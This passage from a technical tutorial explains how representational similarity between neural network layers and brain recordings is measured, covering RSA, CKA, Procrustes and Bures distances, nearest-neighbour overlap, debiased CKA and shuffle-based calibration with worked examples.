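Spearman correlation does the same with ranks instead of values. It gives 0.87 for the AB layer and −0.87 for the BC layer. Replacing the cosines with their cubes, or with an RBF similarity of the unit-normalised vectors, doesn't change the ranks because both keep the pairs in the same order. Angles and dissimilarities reverse the order, but the correlation stays the same if both matrices are reversed. However, ranks exaggerate tiny differences. If half of all pairs have cosines between 0.500 and 0.501, their order may be noise, but it counts as much as the order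 of the other half.

Klabunde and colleagues report that the original version of RSA used Pearson correlation to compute each matrix and Spearman correlation to compare them. The choice of correlation for comparing matrices may matter little in practice. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared the brain activity of people looking at scenes with that of other people and with vision and language models. Switching from Pearson to Spearman barely changed the resulting maps, which had a correlation of 0.99 across brain regions.

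### CKA: centring both matrices

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the alignment from above, applied after centring. The centring matrix H = I − 11ᵀ/n, where 1 is a column of n ones, subtracts each column's mean from a matrix with n rows. Multiplying a Gram matrix by H on both sides therefore gives the Gram matrix of the centred activations, because HKH = (HX)(HX)ᵀ. Entry by entry, the calculation is

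(HKH)ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − mean of row i − mean of column j + mean of all entries.

For S, the row means are 0.813, 0.773 and 0.613, and the overall mean is 0.733. The entry for A and B becomes 0.96 − 0.813 − 0.773 + 0.733 = 0.107. The whole centred matrix is

| HSH | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.107 | 0.107 | −0.213 |
| B | 0.107 | 0.187 | −0.293 |
| C | −0.213 | −0.293 | 0.507 |

Each row now sums to zero, apart from rounding. The next step multiplies matching entries of the two centred matrices and adds up the products. Divided by (n − 1)², this sum is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC):

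HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²,

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. HSIC grows with the scale of the activations, so CKA divides it by its values for each matrix with itself:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) HSIC(L, L)).

For S and the AB layer, HSIC is 1.013/4 = 0.253 and CKA is 0.99. For the BC layer, CKA is 0.21.

| Score | AB layer | BC layer |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment without centring | 0.93 | 0.71 |
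| RSA, Pearson | 0.98 | −0.65 |
| RSA, Spearman | 0.87 | −0.87 |
| CKA | 0.99 | 0.21 |

CKA can't be negative, so it can't show that two layers group inputs in opposite ways. Its null score for three inputs is also well above zero. A layer that pairs A with C has a CKA of 0.36, and the average over the three possible pairings is 0.52, whereas the three Pearson correlations average 0. This bias shrinks as the number of inputs grows, and a debiased version of CKA corrects for it.

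In the earlier example with c = 0.32 and s = 0.05, centring removes the constant 0.32 from both matrices. The remaining off-diagonal values are mostly scatter, which is unrelated between the two matrices. CKA therefore tends to 0 as the number of inputs grows, while the uncentred alignment stays at 0.98.

Gretton and colleagues introduced HSIC in 2005 as a statistical test of whether two sets of variables are independent. With certain kernels, including the RBF kernel, its value for unlimited data is zero only if the two sets are independent. With dot products, it can only detect linear relationships. If one neuron has the activations −1, 0 and 1 for three inputs and another has their squares, 1, 0 and 1, linear HSIC is 0 even though the first neuron determines the second. Kornblith and colleagues got similar results with RBF kernels and dot products in most of their experiments. "CKA" alone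 usually means the linear version. For centred activations, linear CKA is the same as the RV coefficient, which Robert and Escoufier proposed in 1976.

### From pairs of inputs to pairs of neurons

The sum of products in linear CKA compares two tables of inputs, but the same number also comes from comparing neurons. For any two activation matrices with the same n inputs,

tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖².

The proof takes three steps:

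1. For symmetric matrices K and L, the sum of all products KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ is tr(KL). With K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, this is the left side.
2. Moving the last factor of a product to the front doesn't change the trace, so tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = tr(YᵀXXᵀY).
3. Let M = YᵀX. The right side of step 2 is tr(MMᵀ), which is the sum of all squared entries of M.

This is true in the example. X contains the unit-normalised activations of A, B and C, and Y contains the AB layer's. The first row of YᵀX is the sum of the rows of X for A and B, (1.4, 1.4, 0), and the second is C's row, (0, 0.6, 0.8). The squares of the entries sum to 1.96 + 1.96 + 0.36 + 0.64 = 4.92, as before.

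After centring, each entry of YᵀX is n − 1 times the covariance of one neuron in the first layer with one in the second. For centred X and Y, linear CKA is therefore

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

and its numerator adds up the squared covariances of all pairs of neurons. Nobody has to decide which neuron corresponds to which, because every neuron meets every other. CKA is 0 only if no neuron in one layer has any covariance with any neuron in the other, and since the numerator is a sum of squares, it can't be negative.

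The identity also saves memory. For two layers with 4,096 neurons each, YᵀX has 16.8 million entries and takes up 67 megabytes regardless of the number of inputs. The n × n matrix for a million inputs takes up 4 terabytes.

### Directions with large variance dominate

A third way to write linear CKA shows which parts of the activations it responds to. Any centred Gram matrix is a sum of simple patterns, K = Σᵢ λᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ. Each eigenvector uᵢ has one number per input and describes how the inputs differ along one direction of activation space, and its eigenvalue λᵢ is proportional to the variance in that direction. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of L. Because tr(uuᵀvvᵀ) = (u·v)²,

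CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² √Σⱼμⱼ²).

The squared dot product measures how closely two patterns agree, and it is weighted by the product of their variances. If both layers share two patterns, and one has ten times the variance of the other in each layer, it counts a hundred times as much.

Suppose two layers each have one strong activation pattern with variance 10 and ten weak ones with variance 1, so that the strong pattern accounts for half of the variance. If the layers share only the strong pattern and their other patterns are all orthogonal, CKA is 100/(100 + 10) = 0.91. If they share only the ten weak patterns, CKA is 10/110 = 0.09.

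Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method, gives the opposite answers. It looks for combinations of neurons in the two layers that correlate as strongly as possible, and ignores how much variance they have. Its mean squared correlation is the sum of the (uᵢ·vⱼ)² divided by the number of directions, here 11:

| Score | Only the strong direction shared | Only the ten weak directions shared |
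|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Mean squared CCA | 0.09 | 0.91 |

Which answer is better depends on whether large variance means that a direction is important. Kornblith and colleagues found some evidence that it does. They trained two networks from different starting weights to sort CIFAR-10 images into ten classes, then checked for each eigenvector of one network's Gram matrix whether the other network's Gram matrix acted on it similarly. It did so mainly for the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. In the last pooling layer, which has 64 neurons, the networks shared only about ten directions, the same as the number of classes. CKA gives the most weight to the directions that training reproduces, which probably helps explain why it identifies corresponding layers in such networks far more reliably than CCA.

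Csiszárik and colleagues conclude that the size of a principal component doesn't directly correspond to the information it carries. They fed one network's activations through a linear map of rank 4, 8 or 16 into the second half of another network. A map that reproduced the other network's activations as closely as possible, and so favoured directions with large variance, gave lower accuracy than a map of the same rank trained on the task itself.

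The weighting also affects comparisons of brains. In the study of scene perception, CKA and Pearson RSA correlated at 0.91 across brain regions, but CKA gave higher scores to the lateral occipitotemporal cortex, a visual region on the side of the brain, and lower scores to early visual areas. *Shared representations in brains and models* attributes these differences to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components.

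### Which differences a score should ignore

A score should change when the activations change in ways that matter, and stay the same otherwise. Reordering the neurons clearly doesn't matter, and there are also strong reasons to ignore rotations and overall scale. It is harder to decide whether to ignore the rescaling of single neurons. This rescaling can leave a ReLU network's output unchanged, so one might want to ignore it too.

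A score that is unchanged by rotations, reflections and the rescaling of single neurons is also unchanged by every invertible linear map. This is because any invertible matrix is the product of a rotation or reflection, a rescaling of each coordinate, and another rotation or reflection.

That would be a serious problem for wide layers. By the result of Kornblith and colleagues from earlier, such a score can't distinguish between two n × p activation matrices X and Y whose n rows are linearly independent. The proof is short:

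1. Add p − n rows to X so that it becomes an invertible p × p matrix X′. Do the same for Y to get Y′.
2. Let A be the inverse of X′ times Y′. A is invertible and X′A = Y′.
3. The first n rows of this equation say that XA = Y. The score treats XA like X, so it treats Y like X.

The activations of A, B and C form an invertible 3 × 3 matrix. Such a score therefore can't distinguish their layer from one that gives each input its own neuron, like a lookup table, so it can't detect that A is more similar to B than to C.

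Training also depends on the scale of activations in different directions. Kornblith and colleagues cite a 1991 result that even in a linear network, gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Stretching the activations can therefore change what the following layers learn, although they could in principle undo the stretch.

Another option is to ignore the reordering of neurons and the rescaling of single neurons, but not rotations. Klabunde and colleagues describe a variant of CKA for ReLU networks that does this. They also say that ignoring rotations is clearly wrong for word embeddings whose axes have fixed meanings, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark".

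| Score | Rotation | Overall scale | Adding one vector to every input | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment of K, without centring | ignores | ignores | responds | responds |
| RSA on cosines | ignores | ignores | responds | responds |
| Linear CKA on K | ignores | ignores | ignores | responds |
| CKA on cosines | ignores | ignores | responds | responds |
| CCA on centred activations | ignores | ignores | ignores | ignores |

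CKA on cosines changes when the same vector is added to every activation, even though CKA centres the similarity matrix. The added vector changes the angles between activations, and centring with H doesn't undo this because the activations have already been normalised.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that the choice of score matters less for hard tasks. Suppose that in two successive layers, an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) turns one network's weighted sums exactly into another's. A ReLU neuron's response has a kink where its weighted sum crosses zero, and an affine map that sends different points to different points can't remove it. The kinks in the two networks must therefore coincide, so every neuron used for the task has a partner in the other network with the same weighted sum up to a constant factor. If solving the task takes at least 80 of the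 100 neurons in a layer, at least 80% of the neurons have partners. They also prove approximate versions of this result.

The guarantee is weak for networks with many more neurons than the task requires, which probably includes most trained networks. The constant factors can also differ between neurons, which is a problem for similarity matrices too. For example, if a layer has 100 uncorrelated neurons of equal variance and we multiply one neuron's activations by a very large factor, every neuron is still perfectly correlated with its original version, but linear CKA between the original and rescaled layers falls to about 0.1.

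### How RSA and CKA are related

RSA usually compares distances and CKA compares dot products, and different research communities use them. Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, showed that they are nearly the same method. The squared distance between two inputs is

Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ.

The first term is the same along each row and the second is the same down each column. Centring rows and columns removes both, so

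HDH = −2HKH.

The factor −2 cancels when we take the cosine between two such matrices. RSA on squared distances therefore gives the same value as linear CKA if we centre the rows and columns of both matrices before taking the cosine. Similarly, centred RSA on the dissimilarities 1 − S equals CKA on the cosine matrices, since H(1 − S)H = −HSH. The equivalence also holds for RBF kernels, where the squared distance is 2 − 2k(x, y) for RBF similarity k(x, y). This distance levels off at 2, so all distant pairs look about equally far apart.

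Ordinary RSA doesn't centre rows and columns. With Pearson correlation it subtracts a single number, the mean of all off-diagonal entries, and some versions subtract nothing. A later version of the paper, Williams (2025), *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, includes an example with three inputs. Here is a simple case of the same kind. One layer has a single neuron with the activations 0, 0 and 1, and the other has a single neuron with −1, 1 and 0. The squared distances for the pairs 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 are

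- first layer: 0, 1, 1
- second layer: 4, 1, 1

The cosine between these two lists is 2/(√2 × √18) = 1/3. Their Pearson correlation is −1, because the only close pair in the first layer is the furthest apart in the second. CKA is 0, because the covariance between the two neurons is 0.

All three values are correct, but they measure different things. CKA measures whether a linear combination of one layer's neurons carries information about the other layer's, and here it doesn't. Pearson RSA measures whether the same pairs are close in both layers, and here the pattern is reversed. The value of 1/3 is the hardest to defend, since it suggests mild agreement where there is none. Williams notes that no arrangement of three points in a plane can bring this uncentred score below 1/3. He regards centring as a fix for the inflated score but says more research is needed on whether it is desirable.

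Because of this equivalence, a result about one method often applies to the other. One example is the error bounds that Cortes and colleagues derived in 2012 for estimating CKA from a limited number of inputs. The equivalence doesn't extend to Spearman correlation, which Williams leaves aside because it is hard to analyse.

### Scores that are true distances

Researchers who compare many networks often want to cluster them or draw them on a map, which requires distances. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that clustering methods rely on the triangle inequality, which ensures that two networks close to a third can't be far from each other. The usual scores based on CKA, RSA and CCA don't guarantee this.

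The distance 1 − CKA can violate the triangle inequality. In an example with three layers, the first has only the pattern u, the second has only an orthogonal pattern v, and the third has both with equal variance. The first two layers have a CKA of 0, so the distance between them is 1. Each has a CKA of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 with the third layer, so its distance from that layer is about 0.29. These two distances add up to about 0.59, which is less than the distance of 1 between the first two layers.

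Angular CKA fixes this by taking the arccosine of CKA. The three distances become 90, 45 and 45 degrees, so the detour is exactly as long as the direct route. Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2023) explain in *Deep Networks as Paths on the Manifold of Neural Representations* that a centred Gram matrix divided by its norm is a point on a high-dimensional sphere, and that angular CKA is the length of the arc between two such points. They use it to follow a network's layers as a path from the input images to the correct labels. A layer that only rotates or rescales its input adds no length to this path.

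Procrustes distance takes a different route. It rotates one set of centred activations until it fits the other as closely as possible, and measures what is left:

d(X, Y) = min over rotations and reflections Q of ‖X − YQ‖.

Multiplying out the square gives ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QᵀYᵀX). The best Q makes the last trace as large as possible, and its maximum is the sum of the singular values of YᵀX, the factors by which this matrix stretches vectors along its principal directions. This sum is called the nuclear norm and written ‖YᵀX‖∗, so

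d(X, Y)² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖YᵀX‖∗.

If the layers differ in width, one can pad the narrower one with neurons that are always zero. To ignore overall scale as well, one can use the angle whose cosine is ‖YᵀX‖∗ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖).

Procrustes distance seems to belong to a different family from CKA, because it aligns the neurons explicitly. However, Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, show that the same numbers come from the Gram matrices alone. Normalised Bures similarity, which has its roots in quantum information theory, is

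tr((K^½ L K^½)^½) / √(tr K tr L)

for centred K and L. The matrix K^½LK^½ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as YᵀXXᵀY, and these are the squared singular values of YᵀX. Taking the square root and then the trace adds up the singular values themselves. The Bures similarity is therefore exactly the cosine of the Procrustes angle, and no search for a rotation is necessary.

The numerators of CKA and Bures similarity differ only in that CKA squares the singular values before adding them up, so strong directions dominate Bures similarity less. In the example with one strong and ten weak directions, Bures similarity is 10/20 = 0.5 whether the layers share the strong direction or the ten weak ones, since the strong direction accounts for half of the variance and the weak ones together account for the other half. For A, B and C, it is 0.97 for the AB layer and 0.45 for the BC layer. Harvey and colleagues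 find that the two scores are only loosely related and don't expect them to be interchangeable in practice.

These scores also relate to what a linear readout, a weighted sum of the activations, can extract from a layer. According to Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Procrustes distance limits how much the best linear readouts of two layers can differ. If the distance is small, a linear readout can extract nearly the same information from both.

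### Comparing only the nearest neighbours

All of the scores so far use every pair of inputs, and in a varied set most pairs are unrelated, so agreement about the few closest pairs can have little effect on the score. Hofer and v. Mohrenschildt give an example with two classes. One matrix has a 1 for every two inputs of the same class. For the other, each input is paired with one other input of its class, and the matrix has a 1 only within these pairs. The second matrix is enough to classify every input correctly from its partner's class, but for n inputs its CKA with the first is 2/√(2n − 4), which is 0.58 for 8 inputs and only 0.04 for 1,000.

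Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap looks only at the closest inputs:

1. In each layer, find the k nearest neighbours of every input, leaving out the input itself.
2. For each input, count how many neighbours appear in both lists and divide by k.
3. Average over all inputs.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) writes the score as (1/nk) Σᵢ |N(i) ∩ N′(i)|, where n is the number of inputs and N(i) and N′(i) are the two sets of k neighbours of input i. For unrelated layers, the score is k/(n − 1) on average. With k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.01, so even a score of 0.2 would be far above chance. Some studies instead divide the overlap by the number of inputs in either set. If 5 of 10 neighbours agree, this gives 5/15 = 0.33 instead of 0.5, so the two versions aren't comparable.

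With k = 1, A's nearest neighbour is B, and the nearest neighbour of both B and C is A. In the AB layer, A and B are again each other's nearest neighbours, but C is equally far from both. The overlap is 1 if A is taken as C's neighbour and 2/3 if B is. Exact ties are rare with real activations but can occur with sparse ones, where many cosines are exactly 0, so the method needs a fixed rule for breaking them.

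The score became popular through *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which argues that different models are converging on similar representations. The paper first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even among models trained on the same kind of data. It then switched to comparing neighbours because CKA's definition of alignment seemed too strict. The reason is sensible, but the choice of score was made after seeing the results.

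*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) follows the same procedure with k = 10. It first scales all activation vectors to length one, so distances and cosines give the same neighbours.

A high baseline similarity doesn't inflate the overlap. If all the cosines between different inputs rise from around 0.1 to around 0.9 but keep their order, every input keeps the same neighbours. A dominant neuron can still change the score by changing the order, and so can centring before the normalisation.

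*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) stresses that the overlap depends only on which inputs are neighbours, not how far away they are. Two layers can therefore agree on every neighbour and still arrange the larger groups differently. For example, one layer might place dogs near cats while the other places them near trucks.

Minimum spanning trees capture some of this larger structure. Each layer's tree connects all n inputs using the n − 1 links with the smallest total length, and the score is the fraction of links that the two trees share. For two random trees, the expected fraction is 2/n. Some links join separate groups, so a difference in how the groups are arranged can lower the score. But if 1,000 inputs form ten tight groups, only 9 of the 999 links run between groups, so the score still mostly reflects close neighbours.

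## Errors from too few inputs, wide layers and searching over layers

Because CKA is computed from a limited number of inputs, it gives unrelated layers a score above zero. This null score rises with layer width and is about 0.80 for two unrelated layers of 4,096 neurons compared on 1,024 inputs. Centring doesn't help, because the score comes from the diagonals of the two similarity matrices, not a shared offset.

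### Why unrelated layers score above zero

Suppose all activations in both layers are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, with n inputs and d neurons per layer. Centring then changes little, so we can leave it out.

1. A diagonal entry of K = XXᵀ adds up d squared activations, so it is about d. The same is true of L = YYᵀ.
2. An off-diagonal entry adds up d products that are positive or negative at random. Its mean is 0 and its mean square is d.
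3. In the sum of all products KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ, the n diagonal terms contribute about nd². The off-diagonal terms cancel on average.
4. In ‖K‖², the diagonal contributes about nd² and the roughly n² other entries contribute n²d. ‖L‖² is about the same, so ‖K‖ ‖L‖ is about nd² + n²d.

The null score is therefore

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = (d/n) / (1 + d/n).

Two similarity matrices can have a high CKA even when all they have in common is that every input is similar to itself. In wide layers, the diagonal entries are much larger than the others, so both matrices are close to multiples of the identity matrix. Cosine matrices have the same problem, since their diagonal entries are 1 and the mean square of the others is 1/d, where d is the layer's width.

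For n inputs and layers of widths d₁ and d₂, the null score is 1/√((1 + n/d₁)(1 + n/d₂)). *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) gives this formula. With 1,024 inputs, a layer of 128 neurons and an unrelated layer of 4,096 score 0.30.

Related layers also score too high. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, consider two layers that share part of their activations and have independent noise in the rest. They prove that for a fixed number of inputs, CKA tends to 1 as the layers get wider, whatever its true value. If the true value is c, the steps above give a score of about (d + cn)/(d + n). The table shows the result for 1,024 inputs, together with the null score of nearest-neighbour overlap for k = 10:

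| Neurons per layer | CKA, unrelated layers | CKA, true value 0.25 | Neighbour overlap, unrelated layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.01 |

Two unrelated layers of 4,096 neurons thus score far higher than two related layers of 128 neurons. Lowering the null score of the wide layers to 0.1 would take 36,864 inputs, nine times the number of neurons in each layer.

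Neurons in real layers are correlated, which lowers the null score. The number that matters is then the effective dimension, usually measured by the participation ratio

γ = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances along the layer's principal directions. It equals d if all directions have the same variance and is close to 1 if a single direction dominates. The earlier example with one direction of variance 10 and ten of variance 1 has 11 directions but γ = 400/110 ≈ 3.6. If inputs have activation vectors of similar length, the null score is about γ/(γ + n). A wide layer with a few dominant directions can therefore have a low null score.

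The null score of nearest-neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1) at any width, because when two layers are unrelated, each of an input's k neighbours in one layer has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among its k neighbours in the other. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, the null score of RSA, which leaves out the diagonal, stays near zero as width increases.

### Debiased CKA

If the diagonal causes the error, the obvious remedy is to remove it. It has to go before the centring, because centring would spread it over the whole matrix, and the centring then needs slightly different constants. Song and colleagues worked these out in an unbiased estimator of HSIC, which Kornblith and colleagues later put into CKA:

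1. Set the diagonals of K and L to zero. Call the results K̃ and L̃.
2. Compute

HSICᵤ(K, L) = [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀK̃L̃1) / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)).

3. Divide HSICᵤ(K, L) by √(HSICᵤ(K, K) HSICᵤ(L, L)).

Here 1ᵀK̃1 is the sum of all entries of K̃, and 1ᵀK̃L̃1 multiplies each input's row sum in K̃ by its row sum in L̃ and adds up the products. The formula divides by n − 3, so it needs at least four inputs.

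A, B and C are therefore one input short, but we can add the fourth input used earlier, D = (0, 4, 3). Its cosines with A, B and C are 0.64, 0.48 and 0.96. We can compare this cosine matrix with three simple layers, each of which sorts the four inputs into two pairs and gives each pair its own neuron:

| Pairs in the second layer | Ordinary CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|
| A with B, C with D | 0.98 | 1.00 |
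| A with C, B with D | 0.02 | −0.53 |
| A with D, B with C | 0.06 | −0.47 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.00 |

The average over the three pairings is the expected score if the second layer pairs the inputs at random. Debiasing brings this average to zero, so some scores must be negative. Debiased CKA ranges from −1 to 1. With many inputs, a slightly negative value usually means there is no detectable similarity.

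Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) tested ordinary and debiased CKA in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. They first compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 neurons with unrelated random matrices of 10 to 250,000 neurons. Ordinary CKA rose steeply with the number of neurons, while debiased CKA stayed at zero. By the formula above, the ordinary score should rise from 0.07 to 0.71.

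They then compared two image classifiers with brain recordings from people who looked at the same pictures. The recordings came from functional MRI (720 pictures) and from magnetoencephalography, or MEG, which measures the brain's magnetic fields (1,854 pictures). As a control, they shuffled the brain data so that each picture was paired with the response to another. Shuffling lowered ordinary CKA slightly for MRI and not at all for MEG. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data and slightly positive for the correctly matched MRI data, but it showed no similarity for the MEG data. It also reproduced an earlier finding that early visual areas resemble early layers and later areas resemble later layers.

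Murphy and colleagues were puzzled that shuffled brain data had different ordinary CKA scores from random numbers, even random numbers with the same mean and standard deviation at every measurement point. They suggest that ordinary CKA also responds to a general structure typical of brain data. A simpler explanation is the difference in effective dimension. Shuffling the pictures preserves the correlations between measurement points and therefore γ, whereas independent random numbers have a much higher γ and so a higher null score.

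Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) encountered the same problem in a study of language models. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, they asked a model to imagine the scenes described in 1,024 captions and compared its activations with those of a vision model that was given the corresponding images. Averaging the activations over all 128 generated tokens gave a debiased CKA of 0.41, compared with 0.29 for the best single token.

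Wang and colleagues added random noise to the averaged vectors to check whether averaging raises the score simply by reducing noise. Ordinary CKA went up even though the noise contained no information about the captions, so they could have concluded from it that noise improves a representation. The score probably rose because noise spreads the vectors over more directions, which raises their effective dimension. Under debiased CKA, the averages scored higher without noise, as they should, and this advantage disappeared when captions and images were mismatched.

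### Recording only some neurons

Debiased CKA corrects for having too few inputs but not for having too few neurons, which is normal in neuroscience because electrodes record only a tiny fraction of a brain region. Having too few neurons causes the opposite error to having too few inputs: it makes similar representations look different.

Chun and colleagues trace it to the denominator of CKA. For centred activations, ‖XᵀX‖² adds up the squared covariances of all pairs of neurons, including each neuron's pair with itself. In a very large population these self-pairs are a negligible share of the total. In a small sample they are a considerable share, which makes the denominator too large. The numerator only pairs neurons from different populations, so it has no such excess. On average, debiased CKA therefore comes out at about the true value multiplied by

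1/√((1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q₂)),

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the numbers of recorded neurons and γ₁ and γ₂ are the effective dimensions of the full populations. With 200 neurons from each of two perfectly aligned populations of effective dimension 300, debiased CKA is about 0.40 instead of 1. More inputs don't help.

Their corrected estimator leaves out the self-pairs, just as debiasing leaves out each input's similarity with itself. They tested it on recordings from about 1,000 electrodes in each of two monkeys. For two separate sets of electrodes in the same visual region of one animal, the true value was 1. The corrected score came close to this even with few electrodes, while the ordinary and debiased scores were much too low. Between the two animals, the corrected score was about 0.6 for V1, the first visual area of the cortex, 0.45 for the intermediate area V4, and 0.3 for the inferior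 temporal cortex, which represents whole objects.

The image classifiers matched the inferior temporal cortex less well than they matched V1, but the match between monkeys dropped by a similar factor. Relative to the match between monkeys, the models were about equally close to all three regions.

Murphy and colleagues presented debiasing as a solution to CKA's dependence on the number of neurons. Chun and colleagues object that it works only when the true similarity is zero, as it is for random matrices. The remaining error multiplies the true similarity by some factor, so it doesn't show up in tests where that similarity is zero.

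*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) explains that the loss occurs because a small sample of neurons preserves a layer's strongest patterns over the inputs but mixes the weaker ones together until they no longer resemble the originals. In a simple model with one strong pattern among many equal ones, the sample contains almost no trace of the strong pattern if its strength falls below a sharp threshold, which depends on the ratio of inputs to neurons. The paper's method estimates how much mixing has occurred and reverses it as far as possible. It assumes that the variances of the patterns fall off as a power law, and it can recover only the first few patterns.

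This correction can mislead when we record every neuron, as we usually can in artificial networks. It treats the neurons as a sample from a larger population in which noise that is independent between neurons averages out. Gröger and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated layers with a shared signal and independent noise, and its score stayed near the maximum at every width, far above debiased CKA. Debiased CKA is better for comparing complete layers.

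### Noise and sample size during training

The number of training examples also affects similarity scores, but this effect reflects a real difference between the networks. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained identical networks on separate noisy samples of the same task. They measured similarity by how well an input's nearest neighbour in one network predicts its neighbours in the other.

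For a simple linear network, they derived the correlation between what two such networks learn. It depends on the signal-to-noise ratio R of the training labels and on the number of training examples per input dimension, r:

- for r > 1: R / (R + 1/(r − 1))
- for r < 1: rR / (R + 1/(1 − r))

With R = 10, the correlation is 0.53 at r = 0.7, falls to 0 at r = 1 and rises to 0.91 at r = 2. The minimum is at the interpolation threshold, where the network has just enough freedom to fit every training example exactly. To do so, it needs large weights along directions that hardly vary in the training data, and these weights amplify the noise. The noise differs between the two training sets, so the two networks have little in common.

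Umar and Laio found the same pattern in nonlinear networks and real classification tasks. Similarity always rose with the signal-to-noise ratio, but it first fell and then rose again as the training set grew. Networks with more similar representations did not always generalise better. No correction should remove these differences, but they are easy to misread. Two models trained on more data may be less similar than two trained on less because the first two are closer to the interpolation threshold.

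### Taking the best of many layer pairs

Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compute a score for every pair and report the highest. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs, and some of these will score above average by luck.

If the scores of unrelated layers were independent and normally distributed, the highest of four would on average be 1.0 standard deviation above the mean, and the highest of 1,024 would be 3.2 above it. Comparing two 128-layer models gives 16,384 pairs of layers, and the highest of their scores would on average be about 4 standard deviations above the mean. Gröger and colleagues prove that the highest score's excess over the mean grows at most in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, whether or not the scores are independent. Neighbouring layers usually have similar activations, so the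 effective number of comparisons is smaller than the number of pairs.

Searching over layer pairs raises the null score more when the scores have a larger standard deviation. For nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, the standard deviation is about 0.001, so searching 1,024 pairs raises the null score from 0.010 to about 0.013. For CKA between independent Gaussian layers, the standard deviation is about √2/(n + d), or 0.0003 for n = 1,024 inputs and d = 4,096 neurons, and the same search adds about 0.001 to a null score of 0.80.

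In real models, the larger problem is probably that layers differ in effective dimension and therefore in their null scores. A search for the highest ordinary CKA will tend to pick the pair of layers with the highest null score, even if another pair is more similar. Deeper models have more pairs to search and are usually wider too.

### Calibration by shuffling

Debiasing requires a new derivation for each score, and it doesn't correct for a search. Gröger and colleagues propose a method that works for any score and any way of choosing among layers:

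1. Compute the statistic that you intend to report. If it is the highest CKA over all layer pairs, that includes the search.
2. Shuffle the inputs of the second model, so that each input is matched with a random other one. Use the same shuffle for all its layers.
3. Recompute the whole statistic, again including the search. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new shuffles, for example 200 times.
4. Sort the 200 shuffled scores together with the real one. For a significance level of α = 0.05, the threshold τ is the 191st of these 201 scores, counted from the lowest.
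5. Rescale the real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), and report 0 if the result is negative.

The rescaling maps the threshold to 0 and leaves a perfect score at 1. For a score without a known maximum, one can report s − τ instead. To get a p-value from 200 shuffles, one adds 1 to the number of shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one and divides the sum by 201. The smallest possible p-value is therefore about 0.005.

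The rescaling corrects nonzero similarities as well as the zero point. In the table of Gaussian layers, a true CKA of 0.25 became 0.85 at 4,096 neurons. The threshold τ would be just above the null score of 0.80, and using 0.80 for τ gives (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.25. At 128 neurons, (0.33 − 0.11)/(1 − 0.11) also gives 0.25. In this simple model, the calibrated score recovers the true value at any width, except that it is slightly too low because τ is slightly above the average null score.

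Gröger and colleagues tested the method on random layers with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 neurons, using 200 shuffles and α = 0.05. With 2,048 neurons and 128 inputs, the CKA score of unrelated layers should be about 0.94 before calibration. The calibrated scores of unrelated layers stayed at zero in all settings, including when the activations came from distributions with more extreme values than the normal distribution. The false alarm rate was at most 5%. When the layers shared a signal, the detection rate rose quickly with the signal's strength. For CKA, the results closely matched those of the debiased version.

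In simulations of unrelated models with 2 to 128 layers, the highest raw CKA rose with the number of layers. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the highest score did not remove this increase. The result stayed stable only when the highest score itself was calibrated, so the search over layers must be repeated for every shuffle.

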